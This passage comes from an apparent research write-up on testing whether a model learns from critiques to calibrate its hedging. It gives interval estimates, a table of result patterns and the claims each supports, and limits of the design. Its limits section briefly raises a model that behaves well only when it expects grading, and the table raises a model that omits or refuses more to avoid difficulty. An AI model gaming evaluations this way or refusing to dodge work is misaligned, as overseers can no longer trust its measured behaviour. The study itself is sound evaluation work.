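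With 153 pairs and four answers to each packet, the 95 percent interval extends about 7 points on either side of a difference. The 20-point gain in the worked example and the 12-point increase in needless hedging are therefore clear. The 5-point advantage on outage reports could be anything from −2 to 12, so it neither establishes nor rules out transfer.

The 8-point improvement in distinguishing weak from strong evidence is also uncertain. It combines two differences, and if their errors are independent, its interval extends about 10 points on either side. Detecting a 10-point improvement of this kind would take roughly twice as many tasks.

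The team should choose one or two main comparisons before it sees the results. If it tests 20 differences at the 5 percent level and all of them are truly zero, it can expect one false alarm.

### From results to claims

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A valid critique repairs no more than no critique | A second try may have helped, but there is no evidence that the critique did |
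| Only the critique with the answer beats no critique | The model can insert an answer that it receives |
| Valid and wrong critiques change the text equally often, after subtracting changes without a critique | The model defers to objections |
| A valid critique beats no critique and an irrelevant one, and wrong critiques change much less | The model used the critique to repair the text |
| New texts later in the same conversation also improve | The model kept to the correction while the critique was in view |
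| Results differ between fresh sessions before training | Notes, a changed model or noise affected the test |
| All trained copies improve equally | Training on revisions helped, but the content of the critiques made no measurable difference |
| The valid-critique copy overstates less only because it omits or refuses more | The model learned to avoid the difficulty |
| The valid-critique copy hedges weak and strong findings more, by similar amounts | The model retained a habit of hedging |
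| It qualifies more weak findings in new health summaries, without hedging more strong ones | The model retained the correction for this kind of text |
| It does the same in outage reports | The model transferred the correction |

The invented results clearly support the claim that the model retained a habit of hedging. They suggest, but don't establish, that it also got better at judging when to hedge.

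### Limits and cheaper versions

The design tests whether the certainty of a model's wording matches the strength of the evidence it is given. A model may do this well and still sound too certain when it answers from memory, and testing that would require some measure of the model's own uncertainty. The critics in the experiment also know how strong the evidence is. Ordinary users often don't, so the results may overstate what a model can learn from them.

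A model that behaves well only when it expects to be graded could pass every part of the test. Distinguishing this from a real change in habits would require an experiment like Højmark and colleagues', and testing internal representations would take further work. Results for one fault, one model and one training method may not carry over to others.

A team that can't train models can run only the in-view condition, so it can't make claims about retention. If it can train only two copies, it should train one on revisions made after valid critiques and the other on revisions made without critique. It can leave out the irrelevant critique, but then it won't know whether any criticism would have worked as well. It can also leave out the critique that contains the answer if it doesn't need to measure echo. The outage reports matter only for claims about transfer. Every version should keep the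 strong findings, because they take little extra work and are the only check on whether the model has learned when not to hedge.
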